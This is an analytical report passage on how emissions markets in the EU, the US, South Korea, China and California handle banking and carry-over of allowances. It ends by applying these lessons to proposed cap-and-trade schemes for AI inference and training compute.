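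The return holders earned is easier to calculate than the return they required. An allowance cost about 5 euros in May 2014, as Kettner reports, and 78.58 euros on 17 July 2026, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). The price therefore rose by about 25 per cent a year for twelve years. If investors in 2014 had confidently expected the later price and required 10 per cent a year, they would have paid nearly 25 euros for an allowance.

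They had little reason for such confidence. Much of the later increase followed decisions that lawmakers had not yet taken, including the cancellation of billions of allowances. The realised return was therefore much higher than any reasonable estimate of what holders required in 2014. It is consistent with companies looking only a few years ahead, as in Quemin and Trotignon's model, but also with companies being surprised by the later decisions.

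### A price kept alive or held down

Carry-over rewarded companies that reduced emissions early. If a company avoided 100,000 tonnes in 2010 and saved the allowances, they were worth about 500,000 euros in 2013 and would have been worth 7.9 million in July 2026. A company that did the same in 2006 and kept its allowances until the end of Phase I got nothing. Carry-over also gave companies a reason to keep cutting emissions in 2011 and 2012, when it was clear that Phase II would end with a surplus.

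However, most of the surplus did not come from early reductions at European plants. I4CE's excess of 1,425 million includes 1,059 million international credits, which leaves 366 million allowances, close to the Phase I surplus. Many of these allowances went unused because the recession lowered production. Carry-over gave an allowance the same value whether a company had saved it by installing a better kiln or had it left over because customers stopped ordering cement.

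The case against carrying allowances over rests on the low price in the following years. Kettner attributes the price of about 5 euros in May 2014 to the surplus at the beginning of Phase III, which included the banked allowances. She argues that the 2013 cap was strict, since companies' combined emissions exceeded their allocations in each of 21 countries, compared with three in Phase II. If so, the price should have recovered, but the banked allowances prevented it.

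That comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because most power stations stopped receiving free allowances in 2013 and had to buy them. If the comparison covers only free allocations, countries could move from surplus to shortage without a fall in total supply. The European Commission (2014) described the surplus as still growing, which suggests that new allowances and credits together exceeded emissions in 2013. New supply therefore added to the pressure on the price from allowances saved in Phase II.

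A low allowance price isn't necessarily a fault, because companies should have to spend less to meet a target when a recession makes it easier. It does harm when companies postpone investment that they will need under a stricter cap. Suppose a factory can install equipment in 2013 that will avoid emissions for 20 years at 30 euros a tonne. If its managers expect a 5-euro allowance price to rise by 5 per cent a year, they expect only about 13 euros in 2033, so they do not invest. At the July 2026 price, the same equipment would have been very profitable for much of its life.

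Policymakers treated the low price as a fault. The European Commission warned in 2014 that the surplus "risks undermining the orderly functioning of the carbon market". Budín (2026) writes in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* that prices were well below 10 euros when the EU agreed on a lasting remedy in 2015, and that the EU wanted a price high enough to make companies invest. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, says the system is only now starting to transform industry. Its statement, *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026), is campaign material, but this claim is consistent with a decade of weak incentives. The EEB also credits the system with cutting emissions in the covered sectors by around half since 2005, so the incentives must have had some effect in some places. Neither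 claim separates the effect of banking from the effects of fuel prices, subsidies and changes in production.

The later rise in the price is strong evidence that the right to bank allowances did not alone cause the low price in 2013 and 2014. In July 2026 companies still had roughly a billion unused allowances, more than half the number carried over from Phase II, yet the price was almost 16 times as high as in May 2014. The price can be high despite a large stock when holders expect future caps to be tight. In 2013 and 2014 holders had a larger stock and much less reason to expect tight caps.

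Their expectations depended heavily on politics, since votes on when to auction allowances could change the value of every saved one. The Commission's first remedy was to postpone some auctions, which was called back-loading. In 2013 the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the European Parliament had rejected the plan the month before and sent it back to committee. The EU later adopted a version of it. I4CE reported that the price was steady in August 2013 despite this uncertainty because there were few auctions that month.

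### How the Market Stability Reserve limits banking

Back-loading was temporary, since the postponed allowances were still due to return. In 2015 the EU agreed to create the Market Stability Reserve, which has adjusted auctions by formula since 2019. Holders may still save as many allowances as they like for as long as they like, but the reserve reduces the number that governments auction when holders together have saved too many.

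| Total in circulation (millions) | Change in auctions over the following 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 | Reduced by 24% of the total |
| 833 to 1,096 | Reduced by the amount above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 | None |
| Below 400 | Increased by 100 million from the reserve |

The first two formulas give the same answer, about 263 million, at the 1,096 million threshold. The total for 2025, 1,023.5 million, was the first to fall below that threshold, according to Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026). The auctions from September 2026 to August 2027 will therefore shrink by 190.5 million allowances (1,023.5 million minus 833 million) instead of by 246 million, which is 24 per cent of the total.

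Under the two formulas, extra saving by companies reduces auctions by different amounts. When the total is above 1,096 million, every 100 extra allowances saved reduce the next year's auctions by 24. The same share of the remainder is deducted each year after that, so auctions fall by about 75 allowances over five years if the total stays above 1,096 million. When the total is between 833 and 1,096 million, every 100 extra allowances saved reduce the next year's auctions by the full 100.

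In that middle range, the reserve works much like the European Commission's 2007 condition for Poland. Under both, companies as a group cannot increase later supply by saving more, although each one still has a reason to save. The Polish condition would have reduced other Polish companies' allocations, whereas the reserve takes allowances from the auctions of every participating country.

Governments bear part of the cost. The 190.5 million allowances they will not sell are worth about 15 billion euros at July 2026 prices, although withholding them also raises the price of those they do sell. Companies that need to buy pay more, and those that have already saved allowances gain.

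Storing allowances in the reserve delays their use but does not necessarily reduce total emissions. The cancellation rule, which took effect in 2023, makes much of the reduction in supply permanent. Any allowances in the reserve above 400 million become invalid, as 270.5 million did on 1 January 2025. By the end of 2024 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion, according to a Commission statement in WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026). That is nearly twice the number that companies had carried over from Phase II. None of the cancelled allowances came out of a company's account, so the EU kept its promise to the holders of the old surplus.

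### The 2026 change to the cancellation rule

On 1 April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling withheld allowances and keep them all as a buffer against future shortages. *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) was part of the EU's response to high and volatile energy prices. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch warned that the plan would "neutralise" the reserve's main function and risk another long surplus, according to Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026).

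The disagreement is about when people expect the allowances in the buffer to be released. If they return only during severe shortages, keeping them limits price spikes when the bank is nearly empty. But if companies expect later governments to release them whenever the price gets uncomfortably high, the stored allowances will lower the price today.

Neither legislative body accepted an indefinite stop to cancellation. Member states initially wanted to suspend it until the end of 2030 and then apply a limit of 800 million allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). The Parliament preferred a limit of 650 million from February 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*). On 20 October 2026 their negotiators agreed to keep the cancellation rule and raise the limit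 from 400 to 700 million. They left a gradual reduction of the new limit to a wider review of the system (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*).

The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. The Council still had to adopt it formally. Novak explains in *EP schválil dohodu o posilnení trhovej stabilizačnej rezervy ETS* that the new limit would apply three days after publication in the EU's Official Journal.

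The date matters because the annual cancellation falls on 1 January. The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026, and the published intake figures imply that it will gain about 247 million during the year. The EU would cancel all 247 million at the start of 2027 under a 400 million limit, but none if the 700 million limit is in force by then. The Parliament's earlier version would have taken effect in February, a month after the cancellation.

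A reserve of 700 million allowances could release 100 million a year for seven years, compared with four years for a reserve of 400 million. But it would release them only after the total in circulation had fallen below 400 million, which is less than half the present total.

### Carrying allowances beyond 2030

Under current law, allowances that companies save during Phase IV remain valid after 2030 without another exchange. Their value then will depend on the future cap and on how quickly the reserve reduces auctions. On 17 July 2026, the Commission proposed changing both in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

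| Rule | Position after the Parliament's vote of 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Saved allowances remain valid after 2030 | Law |
| The EU cancels allowances in the reserve above 400 million | Law until the new limit takes effect |
| The limit rises to 700 million | Approved by the Parliament, awaiting formal adoption by the Council |
| The reserve withholds 12% of the total instead of 24% | Proposal |
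| The cap falls more slowly from 2031 | Proposal |

The cap currently falls each year by 4.3 per cent of a fixed reference amount, and the rate rises to 4.4 per cent in 2028. At that pace the cap would reach zero around 2040, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Review*. The Commission wants a rate of 3.7 per cent from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036, so that governments continue to issue allowances in the 2040s. It also wants to add 250 million allowances to the cap between 2031 and 2040 to finance permanently removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (2026).

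A slower fall in the cap makes saving allowances less attractive, but the proposed reserve rule would have the opposite effect for companies as a group. From 2028, the intake rate would fall to 12 per cent, and the thresholds would then decline gradually, according to Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen föreslår en ny inriktning för EU:s utsläppshandel efter 2030*. Where the percentage formula applies, 100 extra saved allowances would reduce auctions by 47 over five years instead of by 75, so companies could carry more of a surplus into later years, as they did after Phase II. The EEB sees a risk of "chronic oversupply".

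The price fell by less than 1 per cent on the day of the announcement. The small drop is weak evidence that the changes are unimportant, since Reuters had already reported the planned cap rates and traders could have adjusted beforehand. Member states and the Parliament expected to negotiate for about a year. Spain had warned that a weaker system would punish industries that spent early on cutting emissions. A company that had saved the allowances it no longer needed after such cuts would still be able to keep them after the reform, but they could be worth much less.

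## Emissions markets with other carry-over rules

The EU has once let unused allowances expire and has otherwise let holders keep them freely. Elsewhere, governments have kept one of these two rules for many years or tried something in between, such as letting companies keep only some of their unused allowances or keep them at a reduced value.

### Free banking in the Acid Rain Program

In the US Acid Rain Program, the market Schennach modelled, power companies could save unlimited sulphur dioxide allowances before a stricter cap took effect in 2000. In 2001 they emitted 10.6 million tons against a cap of 8.95 million, and covered most of the excess with saved allowances.

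Ellerman and Montero (2007), in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking*, concluded that the companies had saved a reasonably efficient amount. They built a model of efficient saving, chose values for its parameters and compared the result with the industry's total emissions over the first eight years. Many observers had thought the companies saved too much, which would mean they had paid for early reductions they could have made more cheaply later. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, Ellerman and Montero used seven years of data and called the saving "surprisingly efficient".

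The efficient amount to carry over depends on the return companies require and the emissions they expect. In a hypothetical example with two periods, companies would emit 100 tonnes in the first if allowances were free. The caps are 90 and 60 tonnes, and the marginal cost of avoiding emissions, in euros, is again twice the number of tonnes avoided. A 50 per cent return between periods five years apart is about 8 per cent a year.

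| Required return between periods | Expected second-period emissions without reductions (tonnes) | Efficient bank (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 15 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 110 | 14 |

If companies save allowances for 14 tonnes because they expect growth, and the growth never comes, an observer who assumes constant emissions will call 4 of those tonnes excessive. A judgment about efficiency is therefore only as reliable as the return and expectations it assumes. An observer also can't tell from total emissions whether each company saved the right amount.

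Still, the finding is some evidence that large companies can plan several years ahead, although Quemin and Trotignon's results for the EU cast doubt on this. Planning was easier for American power companies because the law fixed the later cap in advance and the government issued allowances 30 years ahead. Ellerman and Montero also link their result's robustness to features specific to the programme.

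### Expiry and the price spike in Los Angeles

RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, opened in the Los Angeles area in 1994. It covered 364 facilities, more than half of them power plants and refineries, according to Wyman's *RECLAIM*. The limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, was to fall from 105 to 27 tons a day by 2003. Each credit was valid for only 12 months, and holders could not bank it.

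The regulator softened this rule by running two overlapping cycles, with some credits valid from January to December and others from July to June. A refinery with both kinds could cover its emissions in October 2000 with credits that expired in December and keep the others for the following spring. This gave companies a few months of flexibility, but they could not use surplus credits from 1994 in 2000.

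The market had a large surplus of credits in 1994. *RECLAIM*, a review by the regional air regulator, South Coast AQMD, attributes the surplus partly to letting each facility choose a peak year as the basis for its allocation. Companies left 37 per cent of the credits unused in the first year and 28 per cent in the second. Because credits were cheap, companies had little reason to install control equipment.

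Demand for credits then jumped in 2000, during California's electricity crisis. South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) records that the average prices of 1999 and 2000 credits rose above 15,000 dollars a ton, the level at which the rules required a review. Unlike the EU's Phase I, RECLAIM combined expiring credits with a shortage, so companies had no savings to draw on, and they could not install equipment in time.

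By a rough calculation, credits for about 24,000 tons expired in the first two years, assuming the percentages apply to nitrogen oxides and the limit fell evenly. That is more than the whole limit for 2000, which was about 19,000 tons. Using a small part of the expired credits could have prevented the spike, although it would have added to the smog that year.

Besides the ban on banking, Coy lists as causes short-sighted planning by the facilities, the long lead time of emission-reduction projects, and delays in registering trades, which kept price signals from reaching the market promptly. Power companies with plants in the area also paid more than other buyers for 2000 and 2001 credits. High credit costs could help them justify higher electricity bids, so scarcity may not fully explain the credit price.

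In 2001 the regulator separated power producers from the rest of the market and required them to install control equipment. Facilities emitting more than 50 tons a year had to submit compliance plans. Companies that had counted on buying credits therefore faced direct regulation.

### Discounted allowances in the NOx programmes

In 1999, a group of north-eastern US states began trading nitrogen oxide allowances that covered only emissions between May and September. *NOx Trading Programs*, a comparison by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the 1999 cap as 219,000 tons. The states wanted companies to be able to save allowances but feared that many companies would use their savings in the same hot summer, when ozone levels were already high.

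*Progressive Flow Control Issues* (2004) describes a rule called "progressive flow control", which took effect once the total bank of saved allowances exceeded 10 per cent of the regional budget. Each company could then use part of its saved allowances at full value, but needed two of the rest for each ton of emissions.

Suppose the budget is 219,000 allowances and holders may use a total of 21,900 saved allowances at full value, shared in proportion to their savings. The table shows how much of its emissions a company with 1,000 saved allowances could cover if it used them all in one summer.

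| Total bank | Share usable at full value | Tons covered by 1,000 saved allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 21,900 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 43,800 | 50% | 750 |
| 87,600 | 25% | 625 |

The company can avoid the loss by using this year's allowances first and adding only the saved allowances that count at full value. The discount encourages holders to spread their use of saved allowances over several summers. Even a discounted allowance covers half a ton, so its price should not fall to zero while new allowances are valuable.

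The discount depended on the total bank, so a company that had saved very little could lose value because others had saved a lot. It also couldn't know the discount until it knew how much the others had saved.

EPA ran a larger federal programme from 2003, again with flow control. On 1 January 2009, the agency moved the remaining saved allowances into a successor programme (EPA, 2015). Companies still had saved allowances after six summers, so the discount had not stopped them from saving. We don't know how much more they would have saved without it, because the same companies never faced both rules at once.

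How saved allowances were later treated also mattered. *The Mixed History of EPA Management of Banked Emissions Allowances*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, calls EPA's record on such transitions mixed and warns that unsettling holders' expectations can make prices volatile and weaken companies' support for the system. A company deciding whether to save allowances would have to weigh that risk along with any discount.

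### How a sales-linked limit makes holders sell

South Korea and China let a company carry over more allowances if it has sold more of them. Both use net sales, meaning allowances sold minus allowances bought. If the limit is k times net sales, a company with a surplus S can keep all of what it doesn't sell only if it sells at least:

S / (1 + k)

The table applies this to a company with 100,000 spare allowances, leaving aside any fixed amount that it may carry over without selling.

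| Multiple of net sales (k) | Must sell to avoid losing any | Can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.5 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 16,667 | 83,333 |
| 10 | 9,091 | 90,909 |

A single company can choose to sell more, but companies with a surplus can sell more in total only if somebody buys. Suppose they together hold 100 million spare allowances, the multiple is 1.5, and the only buyers are companies that need allowances for their own emissions.

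| Allowances buyers need (millions) | Allowances sellers can carry over (millions) | Allowances that expire (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 | 15 | 75 |

In the first row, sellers find enough buyers, and the price can stay near the value of a saved allowance. In the other rows, sellers compete for too few buyers. Each extra allowance sold lets the seller keep 1.5 others that would otherwise expire. If each of those will be worth 70 yuan next year, the seller gains 105 yuan on top of the sale price. It would gain even if it gave the allowance away, so the price can fall far below 70 yuan.

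Under plain expiry, by contrast, a holder who sells gains only the price. The sales-linked limit also rewards the seller with the right to carry allowances over, which pushes the price down harder in a market with a surplus. It discourages the buyers who might stop the fall, because a company that buys cheap allowances as an investment reduces its own net sales and so its right to carry allowances over.

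The price should fall before the date when the authority stops counting sales. Holders who have delayed selling must sell by then, and buyers who expect this can wait for a lower price. After that date, nobody has to sell for this reason, so the price can recover. Holders of an ordinary surplus of bankable allowances face no such deadline.

A higher multiple makes these forced sales less likely. With a multiple of 10, the market in the example could absorb the whole surplus as long as buyers needed about 9 million allowances.

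### South Korea's changing multiple

South Korea's market opened in 2015 and now covers 813 large emitters. ICAP's *Compare ETS* describes the carry-over limits that the government set for each year's allowances:

| Year of allowances | Carry-over limit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 times net sales, or 75,000 for a large company if higher |
| 2019 | 2 times net sales, or 50,000 if higher |
| 2020 | A third of the 2018 limits |
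| 2021 and 2022 | 2 times net sales |
| 2023 and 2024 | Net sales |
| 2025 | 5 times net sales |
| 2026 | 6 times net sales |
| 2027 to 2030 | Rising by one each year, to 10 times net sales |

Smaller emitters had lower fixed amounts in 2018–2020. From 2026, companies that are short of allowances do not have to meet the net-sales condition.

Prices were low while the limits were strict. The government set temporary minimum prices of 12,900 won a tonne in April 2021 and 9,450 won in June 2021. In 2023, companies could for the first time carry over only as much as they had sold. That July, the government set a minimum of 7,020 won, about a third of the average price over the previous two years. Three of the four price floors set in 2021 and 2023 came between April and July, before the yearly surrender of allowances, which ICAP now dates to the end of August. This timing is consistent with forced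 selling, but four dates are weak evidence.

Companies also had too many allowances. Their 2023 emissions were 549.9 million tonnes, 34.6 million below that year's cap, excluding reserves. ICAP's *Korea approves Phase 4 K-ETS allocation plan for 2026–2030* (2025) reports that an error in energy statistics, corrected in 2024, had led to over-allocation. A surplus would have lowered prices even with unrestricted banking. The strict multiple probably made the fall worse, because it is harshest when there are many sellers and few buyers.

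The strict limits did not lead to active trading either. Trading volumes were still low in February 2025, according to S&P Global's *South Korea expands ETS to enhance market effectiveness* (2025), and the government was opening the market to more participants.

Prices rose when the South Korean government loosened the limits. Eco-Business' *South Korea carbon prices jump nearly 50 per cent* reports a sharp rise before the 2026–2030 phase. The government's February 2026 auction cleared at 12,700 won, 19 per cent higher than a month earlier, according to Green.earth's *South Korea's carbon market tightens as blue carbon trading moves closer*. Bidders asked for 2.3 million allowances when 1.2 million were on sale. The clearing price was still slightly below the minimum the government set in April 2021.

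Theory predicts this price rise if saved allowances become more valuable, but the new phase also cut the total cap by about 16 per cent from its 2021–2025 level. Power companies must buy a growing share of their allowances, from 15 per cent in 2026 to 50 per cent in 2030, and the government will hold 85 million allowances in a reserve. Eco-Business links the price rise to the tighter cap and the reduction in free allocation. One change put downward pressure on the price, because companies could borrow up to 30 per cent of what they owed for 2026, twice the limit at the start of the previous phase.

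### China's deadline at the end of 2025

China's national market covers about 8 billion tonnes of emissions a year, more than any other. The government gives companies free allowances and adjusts the number to their output, so the total is not fixed in advance. Companies could bank unused allowances without limit in the first three compliance periods.

In autumn 2024 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (MEE) ended unlimited banking for power companies. MEE's *2023、2024年度全国碳排放权交易发电行业配额总量和分配方案*, the allocation plan for the sector, sets the maximum carry-over in tonnes as:

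10,000 + 1.5 × net sales

The ministry counted sales and purchases from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025 and treated negative net sales as zero. No company could carry over more than it held at the end of that period, and a company that had missed a surrender deadline could not apply. The registry exchanged the permitted amount for 2025 allowances at a one-to-one rate. Companies could not use their remaining allowances for 2025 or later years.

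For a power company with 500,000 allowances more than it needed to surrender, the formula gives these results:

| Net sales | Carried over | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 490,000 |
| 100,000 | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| 196,000 | 304,000 | 0 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | 0 |

ICAP reports that an earlier draft had no fixed carry-over amount, so a company that sold nothing would have lost all its unused allowances. S&P Global wrote that this draft gave companies a reason to sell allowances instead of hoarding them.

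They did sell more. In 2024 they traded a record 189 million tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *China expands carbon market to heavy industries, sets global pace*, which reports that officials credited the banking policy. Ministry figures in Sofokleous10's *Κίνα* (2026) put the 2025 volume at 235 million, an increase of about 24 per cent. The price took a different course:

| Date | Price (yuan per tonne) |
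|---|---|
| Peak in November 2024 | 105.65 |
| First trading day of 2025 | 97.01 |
| Late October and early November 2025 | Below 60 |
| 19 November 2025 | 66.86 |
| End of 2025 | 74.63 |
| End of March 2026 | 79.54 |

Argus' *China's CEA prices surge on new sector carry-over rules* (2025) attributes the fall to companies selling their surpluses under the new rule. The Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics' market review, *2025年上半年碳市场运行与政策盘点* (2025), also found that companies released allowances in the first half of the year to increase the amount they could carry over.

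The price peaked shortly after the ministry issued the final rule, so the announcement alone did not cause a collapse. But in late 2024 companies still needed allowances for their 2023 emissions, and they had another year to build up net sales. The drop in 2025 fits the prediction that forced selling increases as the counting date approaches.

Other changes could also have lowered the price. DICP's *2025年全国碳市场交易数据分析及各季度运行报告* (2026) mentions expectations about annual allocations in February and new offset credits in March. These credits come from projects outside the market, and companies may use them to cover up to 5 per cent of their emissions. Steel, cement and aluminium companies joined in 2025, but they added little demand at first because their 2024 allocations equalled their emissions.

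In the first half of 2025, the offset credits traded at more than 20 per cent above allowances, although both could cover a tonne of emissions. DICP suggests that buyers valued the credits more because they had no expiry date. It also mentions the credits' international recognition as a possible reason, so the price gap cannot be attributed to the carry-over limit alone.

The clearest price reaction came after the ministry announced, on the evening of 18 November 2025, that each steel, cement and aluminium company could carry over 100,000 allowances plus 1.5 times its net sales. Traders had expected the power sector's much lower fixed amount. The next day the price rose by 8.3 per cent, the largest daily increase of the year, and all contracts reached the 10 per cent daily limit during the morning.

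A higher fixed amount can raise demand because even a net buyer may carry it over. If 1,000 companies each bought and kept 100,000 allowances, they would take 100 million off the market. The reaction is therefore good evidence that traders thought carry-over rules mattered. It is less useful for measuring how much they mattered, because the same plan also set out how the new sectors would receive their 2025 allowances.

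The price kept rising after the end of 2025, as one would expect once forced sales stopped. According to DICP's *2026年一季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2026), companies traded 19.9 million allowances in the first quarter of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. Some companies were building reserves because they expected tighter allocations. The new sectors also faced their first real shortages, so the end of forced selling can explain only part of the recovery.

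China may already be changing the rule again. The ministry's draft plan of 27 July 2026 would scrap the carry-over policy, according to Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* (2026). That could mean either that unused allowances will expire or that companies can keep them without limit, which would have opposite effects on the price. The ministry issued the final plan in September. Gao's *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (2026) and LexisNexis' *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market* (2026) describe its allocation methods but do not mention carry-over.

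### Holding limits in California

California lets companies keep carbon allowances indefinitely but limits how many each corporate group may hold. The basic limit is 2.5 million allowances plus 2.5 per cent of the year's total beyond the first 25 million, which comes to about 9.4 million if the state issues 300 million for the year. A company may hold more to cover its own emissions.

A holding limit is meant to stop one holder from buying enough allowances to control the price, a danger that Cason and Gangadharan's experiment did not test. It doesn't cap the total bank, because companies can sell allowances they don't need to others that are still below the limit. In the example, at least 11 groups would have to share a bank of 100 million if none used the exemption for its own emissions.

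If the limit on holdings is too low, there may be too few buyers for a large surplus. South Korea raised the limit for each financial company from 200,000 allowances to 500,000 in December 2022 and to a million in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had admitted 21 such companies, which together could hold 21 million allowances, less than the gap between the cap and emissions in 2023 alone. China's exchange also limits each company's holdings, to its yearly allocation plus a million allowances, but according to ICAP only companies that must surrender allowances themselves can trade there so far.

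### What the comparison can support

| Scheme and rule | Aim | Observed effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid Rain Program: free banking | Let companies choose when to reduce emissions | Large bank, of reasonably efficient size | Moderate: depends on the model's assumptions |
| RECLAIM: credits expire after 12 months | Limit emissions in each year | Many unused credits, then a price above 15,000 dollars a ton | Strong that a spike occurred, moderate that the ban made it worse |
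| NOx programmes: part of a large bank loses half its value | Prevent heavy use of savings in one summer | Companies still held a bank in 2009 | Weak on prices and on the size of the bank |
| South Korea: carry-over tied to net sales | Make companies with a surplus sell | Low prices under strict limits, higher prices after loosening | Weak: the cap and allocation changed too |
| China: fixed amount plus 1.5 times net sales | Prevent hoarding and increase trading | More trading, a price fall in 2025, then a recovery | Moderate on direction, weak on size |
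| California: limit on each group's holdings | Prevent control by one holder | No separate effect on prices established | Weak |

Comparing average prices across these schemes would reveal little about the effect of carry-over, because the schemes differ in other ways. The American programmes fixed their caps in advance, whereas China adjusts its allowances to output. Companies in RECLAIM needed credits for a local pollutant during an electricity crisis, and South Korea's price depended partly on faulty energy statistics.

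Governments also choose carry-over rules in response to market conditions. China tied carry-over to sales because its market already had a surplus and little trading. A surplus tends to lower the price under any rule, so anyone who simply compared prices with and without a limit would mistake some of the surplus's effect for an effect of the limit.

Changes within one market are more informative than comparisons between markets, especially when the price moves within a day of an announcement. China's November 2025 announcement comes closest to such a test, but traders learned about the carry-over limit and the new sectors' allocations from the same plan, so their effects on the price are hard to separate.

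## Carry-over rules in compute allocations and proposals

No government appears to cap AI computing and let developers trade shares of the cap, so there are no prices or stockpiles to compare with those in emissions markets. Researchers have proposed such caps. In January 2025 the US government also limited the number of AI chips that many countries and companies could install, but it announced that it was withdrawing the limits before companies had to comply. These schemes ration electric power, computing or chips, and unused amounts of each carry over differently.

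### Bankable allowances for inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose yearly allowances for inference, the computing a finished AI model does when it answers users. They exempt training, the computing that builds the model, because they fear that capping all AI computing would hold back research. They want to save electricity and let small, efficient developers earn money by selling spare allowances, not to slow the development of more capable models.

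An authority would give the allowances free of charge to every company above a certain level of computing. Each allowance would cover an amount of electric power, for example one megawatt. The number a company receives is:

A = O × B × C

Here O is the company's output, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations an AI system performs. B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the authority can raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that doesn't.

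In an invented example, three companies each do 100 units of computing a year. The benchmark is 2 and the assistance factor is 1, so each company receives 200 allowances.

| Power the company uses per unit of computing | Allowances needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 160 | 40 spare |
| 2.0 | 200 | None spare |
| 2.5 | 250 | 50 missing |

Under Bornstein and Bedi's plan, a company with 40 spare allowances may sell or bank them. They mention no expiry date, discount or limit for banked allowances, so the plan amounts to unrestricted banking, which the EU has allowed since 2008.

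It is less clear what a company would be banking. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so a company that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. If an allowance covers that energy, a company that saves one can draw an extra megawatt throughout the following year. If it limits the power a company may draw at any moment, the company has nothing left to save at the end of the year.

The allocation formula also affects who gains from banking. Bornstein and Bedi cite the EU's practice of measuring output as a two-year rolling average. Under a similar rule, banking would reward companies for computing more efficiently but not for computing less. Suppose the authority uses a plain average of the previous two years, and the second company in the table cuts its computing from 100 units to 90 for one year. It saves 20 allowances, but its measured output is then 5 units lower in each of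 the next two years, so it receives 10 fewer allowances in each of them and gains nothing overall. If it instead still does 100 units of computing but uses 10 per cent less power, it also saves 20 allowances, and its later allocation stays the same until the authority lowers the benchmark.

Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient. Companies that foresee this have a reason to save allowances early, much as American power companies did before the sulphur cap tightened. But the total number of allowances would still grow if computing grew faster than the benchmark fell. In this respect the plan is closer to China's carbon market, where allocations follow output, than to the EU's, which has a fixed cap.

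### What the one-year proof leaves out

Bornstein and Bedi support the plan with a proof that companies use less computing under it. In their model, a company that uses x units of computing suffers a loss of 1/xᵏ from imperfect performance, which shrinks as x grows, and pays a for each unit. Without a cap, it does best by choosing:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With allowances, each unit of computing also uses up something that the company could have sold for b, or would have had to buy for b. The best choice becomes:

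x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Since b is positive, the second amount is smaller. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, for example, the company reduces its computing from 10 units to 5. If its allowances cover 10 units, it sells the other 5 and is better off than without the system.

Bornstein and Bedi leave banking out of their model because it covers a single year. They keep this restriction in the May 2026 revision. They also presented the proposal as a conference paper, *Position*, and repeat in its abstract that the system "provably reduces computations".

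The missing years matter because the proof takes the price b as given, and b depends on the carry-over rule. Suppose every company, like the one in the example, wants to sell 5 units' worth of allowances and none wants to buy. If unused allowances expire at the end of the year, the price falls to zero and every company goes back to 10 units. If companies can bank them, the price stays positive as long as companies expect allowances to be scarce later. The theorem holds in both cases, but its condition that b is positive is not met when allowances expire.

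A company that uses less in one year may also be postponing that use. If it banks its 5 spare units, it can add them to its computing the next year, which brings its total use over the two years up to what the allowances permit. The proof therefore doesn't support or count against letting companies carry allowances over.

### Training permits with a risk multiplier

A cap on training would more directly affect how fast AI capabilities advance. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes that a regulator identify high-stakes training runs and cap the total compute available for them "within a given period". Developers would obtain tradable permits, which the regulator could auction.

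The number of permits a run requires would depend on its risk. Independent evaluators would assess the developer's safeguards, and the regulator would turn the result into a multiplier. A run of 100 compute units would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5. Developers could save permits by improving their safeguards or by computing less.

Christoph doesn't say how long a period would last or what would happen to permits left over at its end. If each permit were valid only for its own period, the scheme would have the same rule as the EU's Phase I. Christoph mentions Phase I's over-allocation and price crash, but not the ban on carrying allowances into Phase II. Without that ban, the price would not have fallen to a few cents.

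The multiplier makes carry-over a harder question for compute than for carbon. A banked EU allowance always covers one tonne of emissions, whereas the compute covered by a banked training permit would depend on the developer's multiplier when the permit is used.

| Multiplier when the developer uses the permits | Compute units covered |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 |
| 1.0 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 150 |

A developer that improved its safeguards after saving the permits could use them for almost twice as much training. That would be a strong incentive for safety work, but the regulator couldn't tell from the number of banked permits how much compute they might be used for. The same problem arises within a period. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 0.8, they can train with 1,250 units of compute, and Christoph doesn't explain how the regulator would keep that within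 a cap on total compute.

Training runs last for weeks or months, so some would cross from one period into the next. A regulator would have to decide whether such a run needs permits from the period when it starts, the period when it ends, or both. If permits expired, a developer whose chips arrived a month late could lose permits it had paid for at auction and have to buy new ones.

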